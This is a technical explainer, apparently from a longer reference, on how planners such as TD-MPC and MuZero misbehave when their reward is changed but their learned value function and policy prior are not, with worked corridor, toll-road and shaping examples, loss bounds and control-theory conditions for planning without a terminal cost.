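# Stale learned value functions when a planner's objective is changed

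## How a planner uses learned values and policies, and what a new objective leaves behind

A stale value function is a learned estimate of future reward that an agent keeps using after someone has changed the reward. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, and mainly concerns agents that plan. Many of these agents simulate only a few steps ahead and rely on the learned estimate for everything after that. When the reward changes, the planner can immediately score the simulated steps by the new objective, but the estimate and the learned policy that suggests actions still reflect the old one.

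### States, actions, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r(s, a). For a four-legged robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, the action a set of motor commands, and the reward its forward speed. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

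A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, follow the control engineering convention of writing these quantities as costs to minimise, which changes only the sign.

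Every value function is specific to one reward and one policy. A network that has learned V for forward speed outputs one number per state, the expected sum of future rewards under the old objective. It does not store the future events behind that number, so they cannot be rescored under a new objective.

### The score of a plan

A planner needs a model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to simulate H steps, picks the best action sequence it can find, executes only the first action, observes the result, and plans again. Because each plan starts from a fresh observation, prediction errors don't accumulate from one real step to the next.

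H steps are rarely enough. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, point out that too short a horizon produces myopic decisions, and that a learned value function at the end of the plan can cure this if it is accurate. The score of a plan then becomes:

score = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t r(s_t, a_t) + γ^H V(s_H)

The formula splits the infinite sum of discounted rewards at step H. The model supplies the part before the split. V estimates the discounted reward from s_H onwards, which is multiplied by γ^H to give the rest of the sum, so the planner can use a short plan in place of a long one.

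Reiter and colleagues note that a terminal value close to the optimum permits a shorter horizon, and that its accuracy matters less as the horizon grows. Longer horizons require more computation, though. They also note that many designers set the terminal value to zero.

Experiments that remove the terminal value give some idea of its weight:

- *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports a robot that followed a figure-of-eight path with horizons of 40 and 46 steps. With the same horizons and no learned terminal value, it fell at the start of each run.
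- In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot-arm controller succeeded in 6 of 10 maze trials with the terminal value and 2 of 10 without. Ten trials each is too few to put much trust in the size of the gap.
- Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, ran a planner on the true simulator, with a horizon of 10 and no terminal value. It did well at locomotion, where local solutions suffice, and failed on tasks with sparse rewards, where a short plan usually contains no reward at all.

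### One decision in TD-MPC

Hansen, Wang and Su's agent, TD-MPC, is a sampling planner that simulates many candidate action sequences and shifts its search towards the ones that score best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts its successor, TD-MPC2, among the best agents of the mid-2020s that use a model for continuous control. The 2022 version makes each decision as follows.

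1. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state z, a compact vector of 50 numbers in most tasks.
2. The planner draws 512 action sequences of five steps each from a Gaussian distribution. The centre of the Gaussian is the previous decision's solution, shifted by one step.
3. The policy prior, a learned policy that proposes promising actions, contributes about 5 per cent more sequences by acting inside the learned model.
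4. For every sequence, the dynamics network rolls z forward, the reward predictor R scores each step, and the critic Q supplies the terminal value. The total is the plan score above, with Q(z_H, a_H) in the place of V(s_H).
5. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences and refits the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them, giving more weight to higher scores.
6. After six rounds of sampling and refitting (more for the hardest bodies), the agent draws a sequence from the final Gaussian and executes its first action. Then everything starts again from the next observation.

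The planner therefore scores roughly 3,200 sequences per decision, and each score ends with the critic's value estimate. With γ = 0.99 and H = 5, discounting leaves that estimate at 95 per cent of its full size. *TD-MPC2* (2023) lists an even shorter horizon of 3, which raises this to 97 per cent at the same γ, and draws 24 of the 512 sequences in its population from the policy prior.

The planner can discard the policy prior's suggestions when they score badly, but that score includes the critic's estimate. If the policy and critic were both trained on the old objective, the critic tends to favour end states that suit the old policy, so the planner may keep bad suggestions. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) describes a more direct link between the two networks in recent versions of TD-MPC, where the planner evaluates the critic at an action drawn from the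 learned policy. The terminal term therefore depends on both networks.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues also warn that uncertain terminal values can change the ranking of plans. Their remedy lowers the terminal value wherever several critics' estimates differ. It would probably not detect a stale value, since critics trained on the same old reward can produce similar estimates that are all out of date.

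### One decision in MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind that uses tree search. MuZero grows a tree of possible action sequences and focuses its simulations on the promising branches. A representation function first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which becomes the root of the tree. Each simulation then has three stages.

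- Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the action with the best sum of two terms: the average value found so far, and a bonus that grows with the policy prior's probability for the action and shrinks with each visit.
- Expansion. On reaching an action nobody has tried from that node, the dynamics function predicts a reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function gives the new leaf a value and a set of prior probabilities.
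- Backup. The search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted leaf value, and updates the averages and visit counts on the way back to the root.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation backs up a value with the same form as the plan score, except that H is the depth of the leaf, which varies between simulations. MuZero then samples its action in proportion to the visit counts at the root.

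Old training influences MuZero's search more than TD-MPC's planning. A sampling planner like TD-MPC's draws most of its candidates from a Gaussian that, at least in the first round, does not depend on the policy prior. In MuZero, the prior guides every simulation, and a branch with a low prior and a low old value may get no visits, in which case a new reward there never enters the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, using the policy network alone, so the prior evidently encodes much of the behaviour by the end of training.

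Board games are an extreme case. Chess, Go and shogi give no reward before the final result, so MuZero's search depends on leaf values and priors. If a user wanted the agent to lose on purpose and changed only the reward, nearly every number in the search tree would stay the same.

### What the user replaces and what stays

TD-MPC and MuZero both have five learned parts, though MuZero's dynamics function also predicts the reward. The simplest way to change the objective is to replace only the reward predictor.

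| Learned part | What it supplies | How the old objective shaped it | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | A compact code for the observation | Training on reward and value errors | Stays as trained |
| Dynamics | The next code, given an action | Training on reward and value errors | Stays as trained |
| Reward predictor | The reward of one step | Direct fit to the old rewards | The user replaces it |
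| Critic or value network | All reward after the last simulated step | Sums of the old rewards | Stays as trained |
| Policy prior | Suggested actions | TD-MPC: maximises the old critic. MuZero: imitates the old search | Stays as trained |

A new objective leaves the critic and the policy prior out of date. It is less clear how outdated the representation and the dynamics are, because that depends on how they were trained. MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it may lack information that a new reward depends on. TD-MPC adds a loss that makes predicted latent states match the encoded real ones. Hansen and colleagues tested transfer by training an agent to walk and then finetuning it to run. Freezing the encoder slowed learning only slightly, but freezing the dynamics as well slowed it substantially. They concluded that the dynamics network holds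 more task-specific behaviour than the encoder.

Other designs separate the reward more fully from the rest of the model. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) trains its reward head as a separate network, using pairs of observations and scores, on top of a frozen encoder. It addresses the case where the physics changes and the objective stays the same, so only the dynamics predictor adapts at test time. The same separation would let a user fit a new reward head without changing the encoder, although any critic trained on the old head would still need to be updated or replaced.

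Some leftovers from the old objective are outside the networks. The replay buffer, which holds the past experience the agent trains on, stores the old reward with every transition. The discount factor can also change with the task. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) sets it from the episode length, which gives 0.99 for episodes of 500 steps and 0.95 for episodes of 100, so a critic from the longer task would discount future rewards at the wrong rate for the shorter one. To move an agent trained on 70 tasks to ten unseen ones, *TD-MPC2* emptied the replay buffer and finetuned the whole model rather than changing only the reward. This roughly doubled performance over learning from scratch in 20,000 steps, but the paper still calls such finetuning an open research problem.

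A value function can also take the objective as an input. The goal-conditioned controller mentioned above receives the target velocity and turning rate along with the state, and TD-MPC2 feeds a task code to all five of its parts. Switching to a new target within the trained range then doesn't make any of the learned parts stale.

### Four kinds of change

The error in the old value depends on how the new reward relates to the old one. In the earlier example of the four-legged robot, the old reward r is forward speed.

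Suppose the new objective adds a term b to the old reward r, such as a penalty for energy use. For any fixed policy, the value of r + b is the value of r plus the value of b, so the old critic is still right about the forward speed of the old gait but omits the energy spent after step H. However, the best gait may change, and the old critic has no estimate for a gait the robot never learned. *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024) scores plans by a weighted sum of the original objective and the new one, and cautions that the action proposals may be poor when the new task is very different from anything the agent has experienced.

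**Rescaling** multiplies the reward r by a positive constant c, for instance when the speed unit changes from metres per second to centimetres per second. The best behaviour stays the same, and every true value is multiplied by c. But if the critic keeps its old scale, a planner with c = 100 gives everything after step H a hundredth of the correct weight and becomes short-sighted. Multiplying the critic's output by c fixes this completely. MuZero's normalisation of values inside the tree does not fix it, because it happens after the search has mixed new rewards with old values.

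**A replacement reward** has no fixed relation to r, as when the robot must now rear up on its hind legs. The old value function can help only by accident, because the two tasks happen to share requirements. Both require staying upright, for example, but the new one may not require moving forward. Most pairs of tasks overlap less than walking and running, which have a lot in common.

If the robot must now walk backwards, the new reward is −r, but negating the old value function does not give the correct new values. Suppose the robot earned 1 per step, so that standing upright had an old value of 100 (at γ = 0.99) and lying on its back had a value of 0. After negation, standing upright has a value of −100 and lying down still has a value of 0, so the planner chooses actions that make the robot fall over. The true new value of standing upright is +100 if the robot can walk backwards equally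 well. The negated value is the return the robot would get if it kept walking forwards under the new reward, which is the worst it could do.

Reversals also happen by accident. A planner that minimises cost has to subtract a value learned from rewards, as *TACTIC* does. If the sign is wrong, the terminal term favours states with low learned value, which conflicts with the rest of the objective.

These cases overlap in practice. For example, adding an energy penalty a thousand times larger than the old reward effectively replaces the old objective.

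### Four views on what to do

- Drop the old value and plan further ahead, so that only the new objective scores the plan.
- Keep the old value and add the new objective to it, since much of what the agent learned still applies.
- Relearn the value under the new reward before relying on it, using stored or simulated experience with new reward labels.
- Treat the model and the policy prior as outdated too, because a corrected value cannot help with states the model represents badly or actions the planner never considers.

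## What a stale terminal value does to a plan

Let V_old be the stale value that the planner still adds at the end of each plan, and let V_new be the value it should use, which is the most discounted reward an agent can expect from a state under the new objective. If the model and the new reward predictor are accurate, the stale score of a plan exceeds its correct score by

γ^H (V_old(s_H) − V_new(s_H))

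The rewards of the simulated steps appear in both scores and cancel, so the whole error comes from the last simulated state.

### Which errors change the decision

A planner only compares plans, so an error that is the same for every plan doesn't change which one it chooses. If V_old is 50 too high at every state, every plan's score rises by 50γ^H and the ranking stays the same. Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025) note in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* that, without discounting, adding any constant to a valid value function gives another function that satisfies the same defining equation. They therefore train the value to be zero at the goal, which fixes the constant.

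The constant offset is no longer harmless when plans end at different depths. In tree search, an offset of 50 adds 49 to a leaf at depth 2 but only 41 to a leaf at depth 20 (with γ = 0.99), which favours shallow leaves. Plans that reach the end of an episode within H steps don't receive the offset at all, because they have no terminal value.

Otherwise, the error in V_old affects the choice of plan only if it differs between reachable end states. Suppose plan A is better than plan B under the correct score. The planner still picks B if V_old overrates B's end state more than A's and the difference, multiplied by γ^H, is larger than A's lead. Since the agent executes only the first action before planning again, picking B does harm only if A and B start with different actions.

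In a short plan, the terminal value can outweigh the simulated rewards. With γ = 0.99, H = 5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the simulated rewards of two plans can differ by at most 4.9, while their terminal terms can differ by up to 95. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which a simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor. After training a value function, the researchers removed all the step-by-step rewards and let the planner maximise only the value of the state 64 steps ahead. The humanoid still stood up consistently. A value trained on an old task could presumably keep steering a planner towards that task in the same way, even if none of the simulated rewards favoured it.

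### A bound on the loss

The loss is the difference between the best possible return under the new objective and the return the planner gets. Let ε be the largest error in the terminal value over all states. A bound on the loss then follows in three steps.

1. **One step of lookahead.** Take a planner that simulates a single step and adds a value U, which is wrong by at most η. To choose a worse action, it has to overrate the state that this action leads to, or underrate the state that the best action leads to, or both. Each error is at most η and counts after one step of discounting, so one bad choice costs at most 2γη. If the agent makes such a choice at every step, the total is 2γη(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γη/(1−γ). Lowrey and colleagues quote this result from a 1996 textbook and add that in some environments the loss reaches the limit exactly.
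2. **H steps of lookahead.** Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a longer plan is a one-step plan in disguise. Its lookahead value U is the best score obtainable over the remaining H−1 steps, terminal value included. Efroni and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same equivalence. The error in U comes only from the end of those H−1 steps, so it is at most γ^{H−1}ε. Putting this in the place of η gives a loss of at most 2γ^H ε/(1−γ).
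3. **The size of the reward change.** Let δ be the largest change in the reward of any single step. The return of any fixed policy then changes by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ), and the best achievable return can't change by more than that either. So ε is at most δ/(1−γ), provided the old value was exactly right for the old objective. If it wasn't, its training error comes on top.

Together these give

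loss ≤ 2γ^H δ/(1−γ)²

For example, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the limit on the loss is 20,000γ^H. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 then requires a horizon of at least 986 steps, whereas the TD-MPC planners use horizons of 3 and 5. The required horizon depends strongly on the discount factor and much less on the size of the change. Lowering γ to 0.95 reduces it to 131 steps, while doubling δ at γ = 0.99 adds about 69.

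### Planning again at every step

Lowrey and colleagues give a smaller limit, 2γ^H ε/(1−γ^H). The version in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) is

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε]

Here C is the contribution of model error, which tends to grow with the horizon and so limits how far planning ahead can help, and ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan. With a perfect model and a perfect search, the formula is the same as Lowrey and colleagues'.

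The choice of denominator makes a large difference at short horizons. With γ = 0.99 and H = 5, the limit is 39ε with 1−γ^H in the denominator and 190ε with 1−γ. In the earlier illustration, using 1−γ^H instead of 1−γ would reduce the required horizon from 986 to 528.

However, the smaller limit applies to an agent that executes all H steps of a plan before making another. Such an agent consults its terminal value once every H steps, so it has fewer chances to make the mistake. Sikchi and colleagues say in their appendix that their proof leaves out replanning for simplicity. Lowrey and colleagues state their result for a planner that executes only the first action of each plan, but their proof assumes that the H steps the agent takes together form the best plan under the stale score. When the agent replans after every step, those H steps come from H different plans, and the assumption can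 fail.

A toll-road example shows that the gap is real. At every step, the planner can either stay on the road and pay a toll of 1.8 or turn off onto a free side road that never ends, so the best possible total is 0. Let γ = 0.99 and H = 10, and let the terminal value be correct everywhere except on the side roads, where it is 1 too high nine steps after the turn-off and 1 too low ten steps after it.

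- Turning off immediately ends the plan ten steps down the side road, for a score of −0.904.
- Paying one toll and then turning off ends it nine steps down, for a score of −0.896.

The second plan scores higher, so the agent pays the toll. At the next turn-off it plans again, gets the same two scores and pays again. It never leaves the road, and its discounted tolls add up to 180. The formula with 1−γ^H would give a limit of 19, whereas the one with 1−γ gives 181. If the agent had followed the plan it originally chose, it would have paid 1.8 once and then driven for free.

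So the larger limit is the safe one for MPC. Replanning corrects for model errors, but it also lets the agent put off the good part of a plan forever.

### Why the worst case is loose

The toll road example depends on errors of opposite sign at exactly the right places, repeated at every turn-off. An ordinary reward change rarely produces that pattern.

The limit also rises with constant errors, which are harmless. If a user adds 1 to every reward in a task that never ends, every true value rises by 100 at γ = 0.99. With δ = 1, the formula gives 986 steps to keep the loss below 1, but the planner loses nothing at any horizon. For a planner with fixed H and no early endings, half the gap between the largest and smallest values of V_old − V_new can replace ε, which reduces the limit to zero here.

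Using δ/(1−γ) for ε loosens the bound further, because it assumes that the agent collects the largest reward change at every step forever, while many changes affect only a few states. For short horizons, the bound can exceed the largest possible loss. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no agent can lose more than 100, but the formula gives about 19,000 for H = 5 and δ = 1.

Experiments with imperfect values are more encouraging than the formula:

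- Jordana and colleagues trained a value for swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor and used it as the terminal cost. The total cost was 4.57 with a horizon of 1, 4.50 with 10 and 4.41 with 20. Even one step of lookahead was nearly good enough.
- Lowrey and colleagues took a value trained on one humanoid and used it to plan for humanoids with larger heads. Performance got worse as the head grew, and a longer horizon recovered part of it.
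- Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, found three steps of planning enough for highway driving in simulation. They argue that a few steps of lookahead correct much of the error in a reasonable terminal cost.

None of these experiments changed the reward, though. The pendulum and truck values approximated the right quantity, with errors left over from training, and the humanoid with the bigger head still had to stand up. A stale value can be very accurate for the old objective and still be wrong for the new one. Its errors are then largest where the old objective gave the most reward, which is where the planner is most likely to go.

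### A corridor with two exits

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test with two exits at opposite ends of an environment. The reward at exit 1 is 4 at first and later drops to 1, the reward at exit 2 is always 2, and all other rewards are zero. The grid version of the test uses γ = 0.97. The illustration below uses the same numbers in a plain corridor and assumes that the agent learns exit 1's new reward immediately but never updates its value function.

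The agent starts in the middle, 12 steps from each exit. At each step it can move left, move right or stand still, and leaving through an exit ends the episode. The reward arrives with the twelfth action, so discounting multiplies it by γ^11 = 0.715. After the change, the agent's best option is to leave through exit 2, for a discounted reward of 2 × 0.715 = 1.43.

The old value of a square d steps from exit 1 is 4γ^{d−1}. This holds even next to exit 2, where walking 23 steps back to exit 1 for a reward of 4 used to be worth 2.05, slightly more than the reward of 2 at exit 2. The old value therefore rises with every step towards exit 1, from 2.05 beside exit 2 to 4 beside exit 1.

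An agent that follows the old policy without planning leaves through exit 1 and earns 0.72. The planner has better information because it has the current reward for each exit. From the starting square, it scores its options as follows.

| Horizon H | Head for exit 1 but don't leave | Leave by exit 1 | Leave by exit 2 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.86 | out of reach | out of reach | Stay inside |
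| 12 | 2.78 | 0.72 | 1.43 | Stay inside |
| 20 | 2.18 | 0.72 | 1.43 | Stay inside |
| 33 | 1.46 | 0.72 | 1.43 | Stay inside |
| 34 | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.43 | Exit 2 |

For every horizon up to 33, the best-scoring plan ends inside the corridor, as close to exit 1 as the agent can get. The terminal value for the square beside the exit is still 4 because it includes the old reward for leaving on the next move. From that square, leaving scores 1 and walking back to exit 2 scores at most 1.02, but waiting scores 4γ^H, which is 1.46 even at H = 33. So the agent waits, and because it gets the same result each time it replans, it never leaves and earns nothing.

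With its reward updated but its value function left stale, the planner does worse than the old policy does without any planning. The old policy at least walks through the exit. The planner uses the new reward of 1 for exiting, but its value function still assigns 4 to standing next to the exit, so it stays there.

Once H reaches 34, waiting scores less than exit 2, and the planner earns the full 1.43. In general, exit 2 scores higher than waiting when H is at least 22 more than the number of steps to exit 2. An agent that starts beside exit 1 would need H = 45.

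For comparison:

- With a correct terminal value, H = 1 is enough.
- With no terminal value, H = 12 is enough, since both exits are then within reach and exit 2 pays more. Below 12, every plan scores zero and the agent has no reason to move in either direction.
- With the stale value, the planner needs H = 34.

The worst-case formula requires a much larger H. The old value's largest error is 2.98, on the square beside exit 1. With ε = 2.98, the formula guarantees a loss below 1.43 only when H is at least 162. If ε is instead set to its upper bound, δ/(1−γ) = 100 for δ = 3, H must be at least 278.

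Many plans in the example tie, because every route that ends beside exit 1 gets the same score once H is long enough. The figures assume that the planner breaks ties by moving towards exit 1 and then staying put. If it broke them at random, it could pace up and down, as some agents have done in experiments after a reward change. At horizons of 23 to 33, it could even wander close enough to exit 2 to leave by chance.

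Adding a penalty of 0.05 to every step, both before and after the objective change, would also change the plan. A planner beside exit 1 with H = 33 would then walk out, because the penalties for waiting would add up over the simulated steps. With H = 5, it would still wait.

### When rewards rise instead of fall

The planner fails in the corridor because the stale value is too high. A value that is too low is much less dangerous. Suppose the reward at exit 1 stays at 4 and the reward at exit 2 rises from 2 to 8. A planner with a horizon below 12 misses the improvement, leaves through exit 1 and earns 2.86, the same as before. With H = 12 or more, it finds exit 2 and earns 5.72. The planner doesn't get trapped beside exit 1, because that exit still gives the reward reflected in the old value.

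This holds more generally. Suppose that at every state, the best action's new reward plus γ times the old value of the next state is at least the old value of the current one:

V_old(s) ≤ max_a [r_new(s, a) + γ V_old(s′)]

The planner's actual return under the new objective is then at least V_old for any horizon, if the model is accurate and the search finds the best plan. Bertsekas uses the same condition, written for costs, to guarantee that a planner's total cost stays finite. The condition holds if no reward has fallen, because V_old met it with equality under the old rewards.

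In the original corridor, the check fails beside exit 1, where the old value is 4 but one step of lookahead finds at most 3.88, by waiting. A user who has changed a reward can run this check on a sample of states before using the old value. It requires one simulated step per action. A failed check shows where the old value relies on rewards that are no longer there, but it does not prove that the planner will get stuck.

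A new penalty lowers rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The agent may ignore a new bonus, but a bonus is safer only in that an agent with an accurate model won't do worse than its old value function predicted.

### Rescaling the reward

A stale terminal value can distort a plan even when the change to the reward leaves the best policy exactly as it was. The simplest example is multiplying the reward by a positive constant c. If c is large, the planner becomes short-sighted, and if c is below 1, it gives too much weight to what happens after the planning horizon.

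Suppose the rewards at the corridor's two exits are cut to a quarter of their original values, to 1 and 0.5. This only changes the units, so exit 1 is still the right choice. But when the planner is next to exit 1, leaving scores 1 and waiting scores 4γ^H, so at every horizon H up to 45 it keeps waiting and never leaves.

Even small changes can make the agent wait when the horizon is short. The agent waits whenever γ^H is larger than c. With γ = 0.99 and H = 5, γ^H is 0.951, so cutting all rewards by 5 per cent (c = 0.95) is enough. This requires an accurate old value and a task where the reward comes all at once at the end. In a task that gives rewards at every step, waiting would usually give up rewards within the plan.

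With c = 4, exit 1 gives a reward of 16 and exit 2 gives 8. For an agent 18 steps from exit 1 and 6 steps from exit 2, leaving by exit 1 is worth 9.53 and leaving by exit 2 is worth 6.87. When H is 5 or less, the planner can't simulate reaching either exit, so it relies on the old value alone, which still ranks them correctly, and it chooses exit 1. When H is between 6 and 17, it can simulate leaving by exit 2 but still relies on the old value for exit 1. The old value puts exit 1 at only 2.38, so the planner wrongly chooses exit 2. Extending the horizon from 5 to 6 therefore makes this planner worse. When H is 18 or more, it can simulate leaving by either exit and chooses correctly again.

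### Potential-based shaping

The other change adds a bonus for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied when a designer can add such a bonus without changing which policy is best. They start from a potential Φ(s), any function that assigns a number to each state, such as a rough measure of how close a robot is to its goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

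γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential pays, moving back costs, and the agent can't profit by going round in circles.

Over a plan of H steps, most of these extra rewards cancel. The γΦ earned on arriving at a state offsets the Φ lost on leaving it, and only the two ends are left:

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

The last term is the same for every plan, since all plans start from the current state, but the first depends on where the plan stops. The correct new value is V_old(s) − Φ(s), so a planner with an updated value cancels γ^H Φ(s_H) and ranks its plans as before. If the value is stale, γ^H Φ(s_H) remains in the score and favours plans that end in states of high potential, whether or not the agent gains anything there.

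Even a good potential doesn't prevent this. For the corridor with its original rewards of 4 and 2, the ideal potential is the optimal value itself, so Φ = V_old, with Φ = 0 after leaving. The correct new value is then zero everywhere, and a planner using it needs only one step of lookahead to act optimally. But the stale planner counts the end state twice, once through the shaping and once through the old value. Beside exit 1, leaving scores 4 − 4 = 0 and waiting scores 8γ^H − 4. Waiting scores higher for H up to 22, so at those horizons the agent stays beside the exit, even though leaving still gives a reward of 4.

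If the planner has no terminal value, the leftover term γ^H Φ(s_H) is useful because it serves as one. Lowrey and colleagues similarly describe cost shaping as a hand-written approximation of the value function. The bonus can therefore help a planner that has no critic, even though it can mislead one whose critic was trained before the bonus was added.

Removing a bonus causes the reverse problem. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe the usual practice of learning a policy with a modified reward and then using it on the original task. A value learned with shaping equals the original value minus Φ. If a planner combines it with the original reward, every plan's score is too low by γ^H Φ(s_H), which penalises the end states the designer wanted to encourage. With the ideal potential, which equals the original value, the learned value is zero everywhere,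 so removing the shaping leaves the planner with no guidance beyond its horizon.

As with rescaling, the old value can be corrected exactly for shaping without any training. The user subtracts Φ from the old value after adding shaping, or adds Φ back after removing shaping. This requires knowing c or Φ, which is easy for someone who made the change deliberately and harder if the new reward is a learned network.

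Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of change preserves the best policy in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Other changes may alter the best policy, and no simple formula then converts the old value into the new one.

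## The case for dropping the old value and planning further ahead

When no formula can correct the old value, the simplest response is to stop relying on it.

The case for dropping the old value and planning further ahead is strongest when the model is task-independent, that is, when it predicts the next state equally well whatever the reward. Such a model stays correct when the objective changes, so the planner needs only the new reward, which it can immediately apply to every simulated step without new experience or retraining. Rewards beyond the end of the plan also matter less as the plan gets longer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of the state at the end of the plan has a weight of 61 per cent when the plan is H = 50 steps long, but only 1 per cent when H = 459.

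*Deep Value Model Predictive Control* (Farshidian, Hoeller and Hutter, 2019) proves a bound on how far the planner can depart from optimal behaviour. The bound shrinks as the planning horizon H grows, in the same way as Lowrey and colleagues' bound. At γ = 0.99, increasing H from 5 steps to 50 divides the bound by about 13.

### A longer horizon or a zero terminal value

A user can plan further ahead without dropping the old value, or drop it without planning further ahead. Lengthening H while keeping the stale value leaves the error in place but reduces its weight. Setting the terminal value to zero removes the old objective, but the planner then ignores any reward after the last simulated step. In the corridor with two exits, zero worked better, needing 12 steps compared with 34 for the stale value.

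For a planner with a fixed horizon, the safer choice depends on how much the error varies between reachable end states. The error is V_old − V_new with the stale value and −V_new with zero. Zero is therefore safer when the new value varies less between those states than V_old − V_new does. Some examples:

- If the goal has moved, the old value is highest around a place that no longer gives any reward. Zero is usually safer.
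- If the user has added a small energy penalty, the stale value omits only the penalty, while zero throws away everything the agent learned about walking. The stale value is safer.
- If the user has multiplied the reward by an unknown positive constant c, the stale value is wrong by |1−c|V_old and zero is wrong by cV_old. The stale value has the smaller error when c is above 1/2, and zero when c is below it.
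- If a robot must walk backwards instead of forwards and does both equally well, standing upright is worth as much as before. The stale value is then nearly right even though the reward has reversed. With H = 5 and no terminal value, the same robot might throw itself backwards, because it would spend most of the time on the floor after the plan ends.

If rewards are never negative, an agent with no terminal value can use a shorter planning horizon. After executing the first step of a plan, the planner can keep the rest and add one more step, which can't lower the score. So if the model is accurate and the search finds the best plan, the agent's return is at least the predicted return of its first plan. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that predicted return is at most 100γ^H below the best possible return. Keeping the loss below 1 then takes a horizon of 459 steps, compared with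 the 986 that the general formula requires for an arbitrary stale value.

A planner that minimises penalties and has no terminal value ignores all penalties after step H, so it may put off a necessary but penalised action forever. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step it lies on the floor and a single penalty of 10 for getting up, with no penalties afterwards. Without discounting, lying still for the whole plan gives a total penalty of H. If H is below 10, the robot therefore stays on the floor, and because the planner makes the same choice every time it replans, the robot never gets up. If H is 11 or more, it gets up immediately.

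### What control theory guarantees

Control engineers have worked out when a planner without a terminal cost still reaches its target. Much of the theory comes from Lars Grüne, Jürgen Pannek and their co-workers, and Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, summarise it. Let V_H be the cost of the best H-step plan from a state. The central requirement is that, for some number α above 0 and at most 1,

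V_H(next state) ≤ V_H(current state) − α × (cost of the current step)

The planned cost then keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Adding up the inequality over all steps also shows that the agent's total cost is at most V_H(start)/α. Since V_H leaves out later costs, this is at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost. With α = 0.5, for instance, the total cost is at most twice the optimum.

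The robot on the floor shows how this depends on H. With H = 9, the cost of the best plan stays at 9 at every step, so no positive α satisfies the inequality. With H = 11, the robot gets up at a cost of 10 and the planned cost falls from 10 to 0, which gives α = 1.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The cost of a step is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it, as a squared distance does.
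- The best plan, however long, never costs more than a fixed multiple of the current step's cost. In the floor example the multiple is 10. If this holds, a long enough horizon always makes α positive.
- If there are hard limits on the state, every permitted state has an action that leads to another permitted state. Perez and colleagues call this very hard to ensure. Later work manages with less, but typically needs very long horizons.
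- The model is exact.

*Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizons* (2012) offers one way to shorten the required horizon, which is to execute more than one step of each plan before replanning. With a suitable number of steps, the required horizon grows only linearly with the assumed difficulty of reaching the target. This fits the toll road example, where the agent lost money only because it replanned at every step.

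Many reinforcement learning objectives don't satisfy the first condition. A reward for running speed, for example, has no target state at which the robot can rest at zero cost. Control engineers call a planning problem economic when the cost measures something other than distance from a chosen target. Alamir and Pannocchia (2020), in *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint*, write that people generally think a planner for such problems can't have both a short horizon and no final constraint. Their formulation has both, although the horizon must still be long enough for the system to reach the region it is heading for.

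Perez and colleagues propose a terminal cost that can't become stale. Their planner simulates N ordinary steps, then M more steps whose costs it multiplies by a weight λ of at least 1/α. These weighted steps serve as the terminal cost, and the planner computes them from the current objective each time it plans. A larger weight extends the guarantee to more starting states. The drawback is that the planner must simulate N + M steps, and M must itself be large enough to satisfy the inequality.

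### Computation, search and distant rewards

Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* that computation grows at best linearly with the horizon. Searching for the best action sequence can take much more computation than simulating one. With four possible actions per step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and about a trillion of 20 steps, which is why Sikchi and colleagues describe the growth in computation as exponential.

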